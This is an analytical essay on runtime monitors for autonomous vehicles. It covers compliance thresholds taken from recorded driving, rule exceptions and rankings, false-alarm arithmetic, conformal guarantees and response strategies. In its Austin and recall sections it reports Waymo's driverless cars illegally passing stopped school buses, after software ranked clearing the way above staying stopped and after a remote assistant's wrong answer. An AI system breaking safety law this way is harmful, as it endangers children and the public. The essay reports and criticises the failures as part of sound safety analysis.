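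Part of the problem is that the formula's trigger for the speed rule checks the type of road, the signs and the lane, but not whether the traffic ahead leaves room to drive faster. The 95.06% is therefore weak evidence that Chinese drivers are reckless, but good evidence that a literal version of the rule is useless in a traffic jam.

Yu and colleagues installed the monitor on an industrial computer in a self-driving commercial vehicle made by FAW Jiefang and staged three violations at a motorway test site in Shandong. When the vehicle approached a slower one, the monitor flagged a violation once the gap fell to 50 metres. When the vehicle drove along a lane line, the monitor flagged a violation six seconds after the vehicle first touched the line. The third violation was a lane change too close in front of another vehicle. Each computation took about 1.3 milliseconds. The tests show that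 the software applies its thresholds promptly, but they don't show that the thresholds are right.

### Setting a compliance threshold from common practice

The regulations specify the 50-metre gap and the 100 km/h minimum. For vague phrases such as "not impede", Yu and colleagues take the compliance thresholds from recorded driving, guided by two principles. A manoeuvre must leave enough room to avoid a collision ("No Crashes"), and it must not make another driver brake or swerve noticeably ("No Changes").

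The simplest case is the ban on driving "over or on" the lane line. Every lane change crosses a line, so the monitor has to allow some time on it. In 99.04% of 1,753 complete lane changes, the vehicle was on the line for six seconds or less. Yu and colleagues therefore count a vehicle as breaking the law if it stays on the line for more than six seconds.

Article 44, which took more work, allows a lane change only if the driver doesn't impede vehicles in the other lane. The researchers judged this by how the vehicle behind responded. They counted it as disturbed if it decelerated at more than 0.7 m/s² or moved outside the range in which drivers normally drift within a lane. The deceleration limit comes from a United Nations regulation under which brake lights should stay off during gentler slowing.

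They removed cases in which the rear vehicle was already braking, drifting or changing lanes. That left 767 lane changes, and in 33 of them the rear vehicle was clearly disturbed. A search algorithm then looked for the straight line that best separated lawful lane changes from unlawful ones. If Δv is the speed of the vehicle changing lanes minus the speed of the one behind, in metres per second, the minimum gap in metres is

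d = 50, if Δv < −10.7
d = 13.6 − 3.4Δv, if −10.7 ≤ Δv ≤ 4
d = 0, if Δv > 4

A driver needs a gap of 13.6 metres at equal speeds and 23.8 metres if the vehicle behind is 3 m/s faster.

No line cleanly separates lawful from unlawful lane changes, because some drivers keep their speed when a car cuts in just ahead, while others brake for one much further away. Here a false alarm is a flag on a lawful lane change, and a missed detection is an unlawful one that passes. Yu and colleagues tried maximum false-alarm rates from 0% to 30% and scored each resulting line by the number of correct verdicts, with a separate weight for violations caught. The 24% limit scored best, with 160 false alarms and 8 missed detections. The researchers rejected looser limits because the false-alarm rate would then have exceeded the missed-detection rate.

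That choice is hard to defend for this purpose. Yu and colleagues themselves say that a monitor used for government enforcement should have a low tolerance for false alarms. If the 33 disturbed vehicles are the violations that the line was meant to detect, it detected 25 of them, but only about one in seven of its flags was correct. On the full motorway dataset, the rule flagged 704 of 3,729 lane changes, or 18.88%. Yu and colleagues attribute this to aggressive drivers, but a rule with a false-alarm rate of more than 20% could produce that many flags even if no driver had impeded another.

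Yu and colleagues struck a different balance for left turns across oncoming traffic. The threshold is a gap of 3.4 seconds between the times the two vehicles would reach the point where their paths cross. It allowed a false-alarm rate of 6%, with 9 false alarms and 42 missed detections among 341 turns. Weighing false alarms against missed detections therefore produced a strict rule on the motorway and a lenient one at the junction. The slope of the lane-change line is also 3.4 seconds, and they conclude that drivers accept the same time gap whatever the road, but two matching numbers seem like weak evidence for such a general claim.

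### Whether this interprets the law or replaces it

Yu and colleagues give several reasons for using common practice. Driving handbooks offer advice, so a driver who ignores one hasn't necessarily broken the law. Safe-distance formulas tend to require more distance than drivers usually keep. In their lane-change data, most vehicles kept less than the distance required by one widely used formula, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They argue that it is hard to blame a driver for falling short of a safety model when no incident has occurred, or to persuade people to accept a penalty for driving as most others do.

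These reasons apply most strongly to fining human drivers. A developer could program an autonomous car to keep a longer gap than most people do, without having to persuade a driver. Yu and colleagues accept that stricter thresholds can improve safety when software uses them to plan. They argue for common practice as the standard for judging violations afterwards.

The motorway limit for impeding a rear vehicle is a reasonable interpretation of the article, even if it raises too many false alarms. Impeding someone means having an effect on them, and the researchers looked for that effect in the data. The six-second limit for lane changes is closer to the statistical standard, because it marks the point beyond which a lane change is rare. The calculation doesn't test whether seven seconds on the line endangers or delays anyone. If drivers in another city took longer to change lanes, the same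 method would give a longer legal limit there.

Common practice also affects only the vague rules, so its influence depends on whether the drafters happened to specify a number. The monitor keeps the 50-metre rule although 84.46% of the vehicles checked broke it. If the article had required an "appropriate" distance, the researchers' method would probably have produced a threshold that most of those drivers met.

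Combining the two kinds of threshold can make the monitor flag a driver because of someone else's lawful lane change. Suppose two cars are doing 80 km/h and one changes lanes 14 metres ahead of the other. The lane change is lawful because the gap exceeds 13.6 metres, but it leaves the driver behind 36 metres too close, so the monitor flags that driver. The German formula avoids this by giving a driver time to restore the gap after another car cuts in.

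Recorded traffic also includes bad drivers. The draft British safety principles would exclude impaired and inattentive people from any human benchmark, but drone footage doesn't show which drivers are impaired. Yu and colleagues call for larger datasets of real violations, and they want government agencies and other interested parties to set the final thresholds together.

### A stopped school bus in Austin

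On congested motorways, the majority's behaviour looks more sensible than the rule, but an incident in Texas involving Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, suggests the opposite. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, is still examining the incident and gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

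At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no central divider. The weather was clear and dry. A Waymo car with nobody inside, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop.

Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who can advise a driverless car: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus on the Waymo car's side of the road. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

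Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and to remain stopped. While the Waymo car is stopped, it is obeying the law but is abnormal compared with the surrounding traffic, and when it moves off, it breaks the law but behaves like the traffic around it.

| Behaviour | Texas law | Surrounding traffic |
|---|---|---|
| The Waymo car waits for the bus | Normal | Abnormal, because the other cars keep going |
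| The Waymo car passes the bus | Abnormal | Normal, because five other cars do the same |

A monitor that compared the car with its neighbours would have flagged it as abnormal while it was obeying the law and cleared it when it broke the law. A detector trained on a large collection of American driving might do better, if most drivers elsewhere stop for school buses. A definition of normal as "what most drivers do" therefore needs to specify which drivers it includes. The car can observe the six vehicles near it on one street in one morning, but they are a poor sample to define normal driving.

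The other cars may have influenced the Waymo car. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that their passing prompted the question to the remote assistant. The NTSB gives the order of events but doesn't say that one caused the other.

The Austin case is also a useful test of the two principles from the Chinese study. Nobody crashed, and the NTSB's account doesn't mention anyone having to brake or swerve. If Texas law only required drivers to take care around school buses, a researcher who set the threshold from recordings like this one could easily conclude that passing was acceptable. The rule against passing exists for the rare occasion when a child steps into the road, which a few hours of recordings probably won't include.

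This seems to be the important difference from vehicle 9629. Congestion left that driver no practical way to comply, and complying would have done little for anyone's safety, whereas the drivers in Austin could have waited. A monitor cannot distinguish these two kinds of case from the text of a rule or the share of drivers who break it.

A legal monitor could also have missed the violation, because it would not have applied the school-bus rule if it had accepted the assistant's answer.

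### The recall and what followed

The Austin incident came after Waymo had already recalled its software for a similar fault. On 17 October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating how Waymo's cars behave around stopped school buses. According to NHTSA's letter to the company, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a Waymo car prompted the investigation when it came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus near students who were getting off, and turned left around it. In the document that opened the investigation, NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

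Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. According to the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had designed its cars to avoid impeding priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could calculate that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way, even though the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

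This feature had caused no such problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was impeding a priority vehicle. The first known case came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove past the stop arm. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

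The failure therefore combined a doubtful prediction with a ranking that put "don't impede" above "stay stopped". Waymo changed the ranking in a software update that reached all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, so moving out of the way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. This is probably more reliable than correcting the prediction alone, because the car should stay stopped even when the prediction is wrong. But it helps only if the car recognises that the signals are active, and on 12 January the remote assistant told the car they weren't.

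Before Waymo decided on the recall, its safety board reviewed how often people pass school buses improperly. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo believed its updated cars did better than human drivers in these situations. That could well be true, and it is relevant to how much danger the cars add, but it doesn't make passing a stopped school bus lawful. NHTSA's letter asked Waymo to explain when a car or a remote assistant may decide to proceed despite a stopped bus, and whether the company believes its approach complies with every applicable law.

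The incidents continued after Waymo said it had updated its software. The Austin school district reported five in November, although some may have involved cars that hadn't yet received the update. The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and Waymo refused. According to Shepardson, Texas officials had reported at least 19 violations before the recall. The NTSB also lists an incident on 14 January, two days after the one on East Oltorf Street, which involved a bus on a route for students with special needs.

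In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix. The fix therefore did not end the problem, but it may still have made incidents less frequent, since the cars were on the road for about two months between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the update, and for nearly a year afterwards.

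Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which quotes the agency's filing, adds that NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential and has closed its earlier investigation in favour of the query. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices it and issues a ticket. The query could lead NHTSA to demand another recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

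### Exceptions to a rule

Waymo's original software broke one rule to follow another. Sometimes that is the right decision, such as when a car crosses a solid line to pass a fallen tree. A monitor that flags every such crossing reports good decisions as faults, so researchers have looked for ways to represent justified violations.

One way is to write the exception into the rule. Manas and Paschke (2022), in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, distinguish an exception, where a rule doesn't apply or another rule overrides it, from a violation, where a driver breaks a rule that does apply. They write German traffic rules and their exceptions in temporal logic. A simplified solid-line rule with an exception for the tree could be

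solid line ∧ ¬(own lane blocked ∧ oncoming lane clear) ⇒ no crossing

If the car's lane is blocked and the oncoming lane is clear, the rule does not apply, so a car that passes the tree has not broken it. The same method would remove most of the speed violations from the Chinese figures. Adding "traffic ahead leaves room to reach the minimum speed" to the trigger would stop the monitor from flagging cars in a jam, if the authorities accept this reading of article 78.

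Manas and Paschke argue that engineers can easily add or change a formal rule, whereas a neural network needs slow and costly retraining. But a written exception needs its own compliance threshold, because someone has to choose how long a van must stand still before it counts as blocking the lane. The exception also covers only the cases its drafters thought of. It is still the most useful of these methods for a regulator, because it settles whether the car broke the law.

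### Ranked rules

Rules can also conflict when no exception covers the case. In 2019, Censi and others proposed Rulebooks, which Yu and colleagues describe as a hierarchical model of traffic-law violation. The approach ranks the rules by importance and gives each possible path a violation score under every rule. Software can then compare two paths by starting with the most important rule and moving down until their scores differ.

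Here is a simplified example for a car waiting at a school bus, where 1 means the software predicts a violation and 0 means it doesn't.

| Rank | Rule | Wait | Drive on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Don't hit anyone | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Stay stopped for a school bus with active signals | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Don't impede priority vehicles | 1 | 0 |

The two options tie on the first rule. Waiting is better on the second, so the car waits, and the third rule doesn't affect the choice. If the second and third rules were swapped, the car would drive on. Waymo doesn't say in its filing that its software uses a rulebook, but the fault and the remedy correspond to these two orders.

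A ranking of violations shows which one is the lesser, but the lesser violation is still unlawful. A monitor built this way should therefore report both that the car broke a rule and whether it had a better option under the ranking. It would flag any car that crossed a solid line, but would attach a justification if the car crossed to avoid hitting a pedestrian and not if it crossed to save ten seconds.

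A rulebook can leave some pairs of rules unranked, so it may not determine which one takes priority when they conflict. Yu and colleagues mention a related structure called TORQ, which other researchers have used in a real-time planner. TORQ sorts rules into classes of equal importance and ranks all the classes. This settles conflicts between rules in different classes, but an engineer has to rank rules that no legislature has compared.

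A fixed ranking also applies the same priority in every situation. If "make progress" ranks above "don't cross a solid line", the car can pass the tree, but it may also cross the line to overtake a slow tractor. If the order is reversed, the car waits behind both. Distinguishing the two cases requires a condition such as "own lane blocked", so a ranking works better alongside written exceptions than as a replacement for them.

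### Learned exceptions and who sets the ranking

A third approach is to train the car to make controlled exceptions, as Bogdoll does with a reward that depends on the situation. Training can determine when to pull out, how fast to go and when to return to the lane, which a formula leaves open. But it doesn't establish that the manoeuvre is permitted. Whoever designs the reward decides which situations justify an exception and how heavily to penalise a violation compared with a delay. Those decisions amount to a ranking, and they are harder to inspect in a trained network. Checking that the car makes exceptions only where it should would still require a separate monitor with written rules.

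Somebody has to choose the order in every case. Waymo chose its own, which its recall filing described only after its cars had illegally passed school buses. The conflict appeared only after a change to another part of the software, so it would be unfair to say that Waymo chose to endanger children for the sake of traffic flow. But an outside review of the order might have exposed the problem earlier. A reviewer doesn't need to know anything about the software to ask what happens if the car thinks it is blocking the bus.

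Engineers are well placed to find conflicts between rules and measure how often they occur, but they have a weaker claim to decide how much risk to impose on people outside the car, especially when their employer benefits from cars that keep moving. When a conflict involves that risk, the legislature or regulator should decide which rule takes priority, as Florida's legislature did when it let drivers cross a no-passing line to avoid an obstruction. Yu and colleagues propose that government agencies and other parties set compliance thresholds together, and they could reasonably rank the rules the same way.

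Recorded driving can show where a rule is unworkable, as the 50-metre gap appears to be in a traffic jam, but these decisions can't be based on it alone. Every driver in the NTSB's account of East Oltorf Street went past the bus, so a ranking learned from them would put getting to work above stopping for the children.

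## How many false alarms a standard produces and how the vehicle responds

A monitor built on traffic law would have flagged nearly two thirds of the German motorway drivers, and one that accepted only Mauritz's verified situations would have flagged more than 98% of ordinary driving. The argument for flagging this broadly is that a needless slowdown does much less harm than a missed hazard. The objection is that nobody can use a car that keeps braking for nothing, so a narrower monitor is better even if it misses more. Which argument is better depends on how many flags are false and what the car does after each one.

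### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a car meets one dangerous event in every 1,000 hours of driving. Its monitor checks once a second and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless moments. Then

false alarms per hour = 3,600 × 0.001 = 3.6

false alarms per dangerous event = 3.6 × 1,000 = 3,600

Even if the monitor catches every dangerous event, only one alarm in 3,601 is real. To reach one false alarm per real event, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one check in 3.6 million.

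The same 0.1% is much more tolerable when checks are less frequent. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) calculates that an industrial plant with one check every 30 seconds would get about three false alarms a day. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) gives a rate of about one every three hours for a reading every ten seconds. A car that checked 13 camera frames a second would get 47 false alarms an hour.

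### Overlapping frames and combined monitors

These figures count every flagged check as a separate alarm, but one confusing, harmless scene can cause many flags in a row because consecutive camera frames are nearly identical. Suppose that after any false flag there is a 90% chance that the next check produces another. Runs of false flags then last ten checks on average, so the 3.6 flags an hour come from 0.36 separate false alarms an hour. That is still 360 false alarms for every dangerous event.

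Some monitors wait for several flags in a row before they raise an alarm. If checks were independent, requiring three in a row would cut the false-alarm rate from one in a thousand to one in a billion. With the runs just described, this rule removes only 19% of false alarms, because 81% of runs last at least three checks. It also delays every correct alarm by two seconds.

When Xiong and colleagues tested their collision monitor on recorded drives, they counted each run of flagged frames as one alarm, and as false if no planned path led to a collision during the run or within the next three seconds. At one false alarm every two minutes, the monitor detected 33.6–54.0% of the episodes in which a planner's path led to a collision, depending on the planner. At one every 30 seconds, it detected 70.9–83.9%. The test drives lasted only 50 minutes in total, so the researchers couldn't measure a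 rate as low as one false alarm an hour, which they consider more relevant to real use.

*BATON* (2026), a benchmark for predicting when control will pass between a driver and an automated system, reports results at one false alarm an hour. The best models caught between 2% and 28% of handovers, depending on the task. This shows how much a monitor can miss when false alarms have to be rare, although a handover isn't necessarily a hazard.

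The unit of measurement can also make a monitor look better than it is. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) reports false-alarm rates for the same alarm of 5.3% per short interval and 10.0% per longer window, neither of which is a rate per hour of driving.

Adding up evidence over time is usually a better trade than waiting for a fixed number of flags. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, apply a cumulative sum to the errors in a car's predictions of where other vehicles will go. If b is the threshold on the sum and m is the number of errors the monitor examines at a time, then

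average time to a false alarm ≥ m·e^(qb)

where q is a positive constant. Their upper limit on the detection delay grows only in proportion to b. So if raising b by some amount adds one second to that limit and multiplies the guaranteed time between false alarms by ten, raising it by the same amount again adds another second and multiplies the time by ten again. On three driving datasets, the method detected changes 15–35% sooner than the best earlier method of this type at a similar false-alarm rate. However, the monitor can measure a prediction error only after the other vehicle has moved, which uses up some of the time for a response.

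Combining monitors can raise or lower the number of false alarms. If the car responds whenever any one of three monitors raises a flag, it could get up to 10.8 false flags an hour. The three runway monitors worked this way, and together they rejected 39% of the model's correct answers. If the car responds only when two monitors raise a flag, and their errors are unrelated, the rate falls to 3.6 false flags per dangerous event. But two monitors that each catch 90% of events would then catch only 81% together. Errors are also usually related. Fog, for example, can cause errors in two camera monitors at once.

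### Choosing a threshold without knowing the anomaly

An engineer can measure how often a threshold flags ordinary driving, but not how often it will miss an anomaly that nobody has recorded. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested how much this matters. They paired 24 monitors for image classifiers with nine threats each, including new classes of object, blurred images and adversarial attacks. The monitors had to reject the classifier's wrong answers. For each of the 216 pairs, the researchers chose thresholds using four sets of images:

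- ordinary images only
- ordinary images and examples of the actual threat
- ordinary images and examples of the other eight threats
- ordinary images and examples of all nine threats

Examples of the actual threat gave the best thresholds. Without them, ordinary images alone worked best. Surprisingly, adding the other eight threats made the results worse on one overall measure and no better on another. Dang and colleagues suggest that varied threats spread out the scores of both right and wrong answers, which moves the threshold away from the best value for any single threat. Adding the actual threat to the other eight didn't help either, because it made up too little of the mixture.

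Researchers who tune a monitor on examples of the threats they test it against will probably overestimate how well it handles a new threat.

The g-mean, which is the square root of the product of the share of errors caught and the share of correct outputs accepted, was the measure that worked best with ordinary images alone. It suits comparing methods but would be a poor way to set a car's threshold. A monitor that catches 90% of errors and accepts 90% of correct outputs has a g-mean of 0.90, but at one check a second it would raise about 360 false alarms an hour. One that catches 70% of errors and accepts 99.9% of correct outputs would raise only about 3.6 an hour, yet its g-mean is lower, at 0.84.

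A better choice of threshold would take into account how rare failures are and what each kind of mistake costs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculate the highest false-alarm rate at which it still pays to act on a monitor's alarms. In simplified form, it is

f* = p/(1 − p) × d × S/C

Here p is the share of runs that fail, d is the share of failures that the monitor catches, S is the average saving from catching a failure, and C is the cost of a false alarm.

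The tests used simulated robot arms that stop and start again after each alarm. In one set of tasks, 13.7% of runs failed, and a simple monitor caught 87.9% of the failures. Acting on its alarms would have been worthwhile only if it interrupted at most 1.01% of successful runs. The threshold was set for 5%, and on new runs the monitor interrupted 7.25%. With thresholds chosen instead to minimise overall loss, five of eight configurations raised no alarms on the test runs.

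Every failure in these tests was a robot running out of time, so missing one did little harm. A crash does far more harm than a needless stop, so S/C is much larger for a car, but dangerous events are also much rarer. If preventing one event were worth 1,000 needless stops, a monitor that caused 3,600 per event would still do more harm than good.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) observes that engineers usually choose alarm thresholds by hand. Conformal prediction replaces this with a procedure that guarantees a maximum false-alarm rate α, whatever the distribution of the scores. The engineer records the highest anomaly score from each of n ordinary drives, sorts the n scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at position

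k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 999 drives and α = 1%, the threshold is the 990th score. A new ordinary drive is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most 1%. Because each score is the maximum over a drive, the guarantee covers the whole drive, and overlapping frames don't invalidate it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives a guarantee of this kind for robots. Strict limits need a lot of data, since allowing a false alarm in at most one hour-long drive in a thousand requires at least 999 ordinary hour-long drives.

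The guarantee assumes the old and new drives are exchangeable, which means reordering them wouldn't change their joint probability. If the engineer recorded every drive in July, a drive in December breaks this assumption, and the monitor may raise far more false alarms than promised. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which uses conformal thresholds on a two-armed robot, warns that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in the surroundings can have this effect.

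Newer methods, such as the one in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026), adapt the threshold to changing data. This should help with seasonal changes, but a threshold that follows recent data could also adjust to a slow fault, such as a satellite-based position estimate that drifts a little further every second.

A limit on false alarms also places no limit on missed detections. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, calibrate a monitor on examples of serious perception errors instead. The chance that it fails to raise an alarm by the time of the first such error is at most

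δ + 1/(N + 1) + D

where δ is the risk the engineer accepts, N is the number of errors in the calibration data, and D measures how much the errors in operation differ from those. To get a total limit of 5% from a monitor that doesn't simply flag everything, the engineer needs more than 19 recorded errors, and D has to be zero.

In the test, a network trained only on clear mornings steered a simulated aircraft along a runway in changing weather. After 100 calibration runs, the monitor stayed within its limit on missed errors in 900 new runs, and at a limit of 5% it raised almost no false alarms. The new runs had the same mix of weather as the calibration runs, so D was zero by design. On a road, D is unknown and could be large for a kind of failure nobody has recorded.

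For object detectors, the guarantee also depends on what the engineer calibrates. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that enlarging a detector's boxes can make them cover objects it missed, but this fails when the detector found nothing in the image. An engineer who wants a limit on missed pedestrians usually has to calibrate the confidence level at which the detector reports an object.

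### The time left to act

An alarm prevents a collision only if

detection time + decision time + manoeuvre time ≤ time left

Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres a second is 60 metres from a stationary obstacle. Braking at 6 m/s² takes 33 metres, which leaves 27 metres, or 1.3 seconds, for detection and decision. A monitor that checks once a second and waits for three flags in a row needs at least two seconds. With a two-second delay, the car would start braking 20 metres from the obstacle and hit it at about 46 km/h, which is still much better than hitting it at 72 km/h with no alarm. A vision-language monitor might meet the 1.3-second deadline if it takes half a second, but not if it takes 47 seconds.

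Many alarms leave little time to respond. In the study of driver takeovers, an alarm set for a false-alarm rate of 2% per window caught a third of automation disengagements, with a median warning of one second.

The deadline also depends on what the vehicle can do. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored simulated robots to saved moments in 66 failed runs and tried different actions from each. In 14 of the runs, carrying on as normal had a reasonable chance of success from at least one saved moment. That number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a fixed recovery movement. Similarly, a car that can swerve into an empty lane may have more time than one that can only brake.

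### Five responses and the risks they create

| Response | What it requires | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the driver | An attentive driver with time to take over | The driver ignores warnings after too many false ones |
| Slow down | Enough space behind | A following car hits the vehicle |
| Switch to a simpler controller | A backup that works in this scene | The backup misses something the main system would have detected |
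| Stop | A safe place to stop | The car blocks traffic or is hit from behind |
| Ask a remote operator | A connection, time and a clear view of the scene | The answer is late or wrong |

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robotics, concludes that no response is safe everywhere. An immediate stop can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load, and it is dangerous for a car in the middle lane of a motorway. A stationary car can also do harm without being hit, whatever made it stop. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who was stuck behind two Waymo cars at an intersection for 50 minutes before she called the police.

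Continuing to drive can be worse. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that there was a recall in November 2026 over how the cars handled closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections. In an earlier incident, a Waymo car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock.

A vehicle may need a safe response ready before the alarm. Sinha and colleagues simulated a drone that loses its vision while crossing a road. Without a plan for this, the drone may make its emergency landing on the road. Their controller always keeps a second plan that reaches a safe landing area without using vision, and it slows the drone until it finds a plan for getting the drone across the road. A car on a motorway could similarly always keep a route to the hard shoulder.

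Remote operators can handle cases that a backup controller can't, but false alarms would take up much of their time. If 1,000 cars each drive ten hours a day and raise 0.36 false alarms an hour, operators receive 3,600 needless requests a day. At two minutes each, these requests take 120 hours of work a day. An operator can also make the outcome worse, as the remote assistant in Austin did by giving a wrong answer.

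A milder response makes the same false alarms less harmful. When the robot arms responded to an alarm with the recovery movement instead of stopping and starting again, the added penalty from acting on alarms fell by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4. Even so, in the two main sets of tasks, no monitor did clearly better than never intervening.

### The Connected Dependability Cage

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these responses in one architecture, where each of two monitors has its own first response.

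The Function Monitor compares the objects that several AI perception models detect. It checks only objects inside a "Safe Zone" around the car, which it calculates from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. This should prevent many false alarms, since differing detections of a distant parked car don't matter. If the models' outputs differ by more than a set amount on an object's class, distance or size, the monitor flags the difference. The system then excludes any model whose output differs from the majority.

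The Anomaly Monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data. If it doesn't, the car is supposed to switch to a backup perception system that uses no AI. The backup groups nearby lidar points and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. The car can then continue under restrictions or come to a controlled stop. If the car can't resolve the problem itself, it alerts a remote control centre, where an operator can change its settings, stop it or drive it.

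Aslam and colleagues tested each monitor separately on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. For the Function Monitor, they put a box with a poster of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera model classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar model assigned it no class. When the box entered the Safe Zone, the monitor raised a flag and the car made an emergency stop. Stopping was sensible because the box was in the way. But with only two models, the monitor couldn't use a majority vote to identify which one was wrong.

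In the other test, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. The Anomaly Monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture, and the car stopped and recorded the scene. After retraining on that recording, the perception model recognised the person, and the monitor no longer flagged them or triggered an emergency stop. That is an improvement only if the car's ordinary software then brakes for the person, which the paper doesn't report.

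These tests show that both monitors can stop a real car. They don't provide a false-alarm rate, and the researchers haven't yet tested the switch to the backup system. That switch needs testing in the same scene, because a person lying down may not fit the shape the backup uses for pedestrians.

### Matching the response to the standard

The two monitors in the Cage respond differently because their flags carry different information. The same is true of the five standards.

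| Standard | Information in a flag | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | The scene is unlike the training data | Take general care and record the scene |
| What the system can handle | A condition is outside the ODD, or an output is probably wrong | Return to permitted conditions, or use a backup |
| Physics and independent sensors | Two sources disagree | Exclude the faulty source if a third identifies it, and otherwise slow down |
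| Traffic law | The car is breaking a particular rule | Do what the rule requires |
| Sensible driving | A careful driver would act differently | Take the expected action, if the monitor specifies one |

A legal flag is the easiest to act on. If the gap to the car ahead is 4.2 metres too short, the vehicle should drop back by at least that much. That isn't always possible, as the driver in the Chinese traffic jam found, but the planner at least has a target. An image flagged as unfamiliar might show snow, a dirty lens or a new advertisement on a bus. The vehicle should slow down for snow, clean a dirty lens and ignore the advertisement, but the anomaly score doesn't distinguish between them.

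This is a good reason to use different thresholds for different responses. Recording a scene uses little besides storage, so a developer could accept several false alarms an hour to collect unfamiliar scenes. Slowing down needs a higher threshold, and an emergency stop needs a much higher one. In the test with the person on the ground, a single flag from the Anomaly Monitor triggered both the recording and the emergency stop. If one flag did both on a public road, a threshold low enough to collect unfamiliar scenes would probably make the car stop far too often.

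## What a monitor adds to the case for trusting a vehicle

A monitor can support an argument that a car is trustworthy, but it isn't enough on its own, because every monitor described so far misses some hazards and raises some false alarms. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* expects developers to argue from evidence that a system is trustworthy, and ties each claim to a particular system, task and environment. Evidence that a robotaxi drives safely on dry city streets doesn't cover motorways, and it may no longer hold once the developer changes the software. The argument also has to cover usefulness, because a car could avoid all collisions by refusing every trip.

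Engineers set out this reasoning in a safety assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, such as "this car can carry passengers in Phoenix without a driver", and splits it into smaller claims, each supported by test results, analysis or operating data. The case also lists its assumptions so that a reviewer can challenge them. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) uses two lines of argument for software that learns from data. One is that the developer has reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable, and the other is that the probability of a dangerous failure is below a set target.

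A monitor helps most directly by preventing harm, as when Xiong and colleagues' collision monitor braked a simulated car. It can also check, on every trip, that the assumptions behind the case still hold, such as that the vehicle drives only in daylight.

Monitors also leave records for investigators and regulators. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a draft of the state's rules for driverless cars, defines a recorder that stores the car's sensor data for the 30 seconds before a collision. A recorder that did only this would save nothing if a car drove past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. A monitor that flagged the violation could save the 30 seconds of data before it, and investigators could then check whether the car had detected the bus's signals.

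### A location check worth 0.495

Kläs and colleagues work through an invented example in which a network decides from camera images whether there is a stop sign. A dangerous failure means missing a sign without any warning to the rest of the car. The target is a probability below 0.002, and the developer has to show this with 99.99% confidence. In a test on 100,000 images of stop signs on German roads, the network must therefore miss fewer than 149 signs. (Two in a thousand would be 200, but the confidence requirement leaves a margin for luck.)

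This calculation assumes that the car never leaves the conditions covered by the test. Suppose that 0.05% of uses fall outside them, perhaps because the car crosses into France or Germany redesigns its signs. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the intended scope, so Kläs and colleagues conservatively assume that the network fails every time in those cases.

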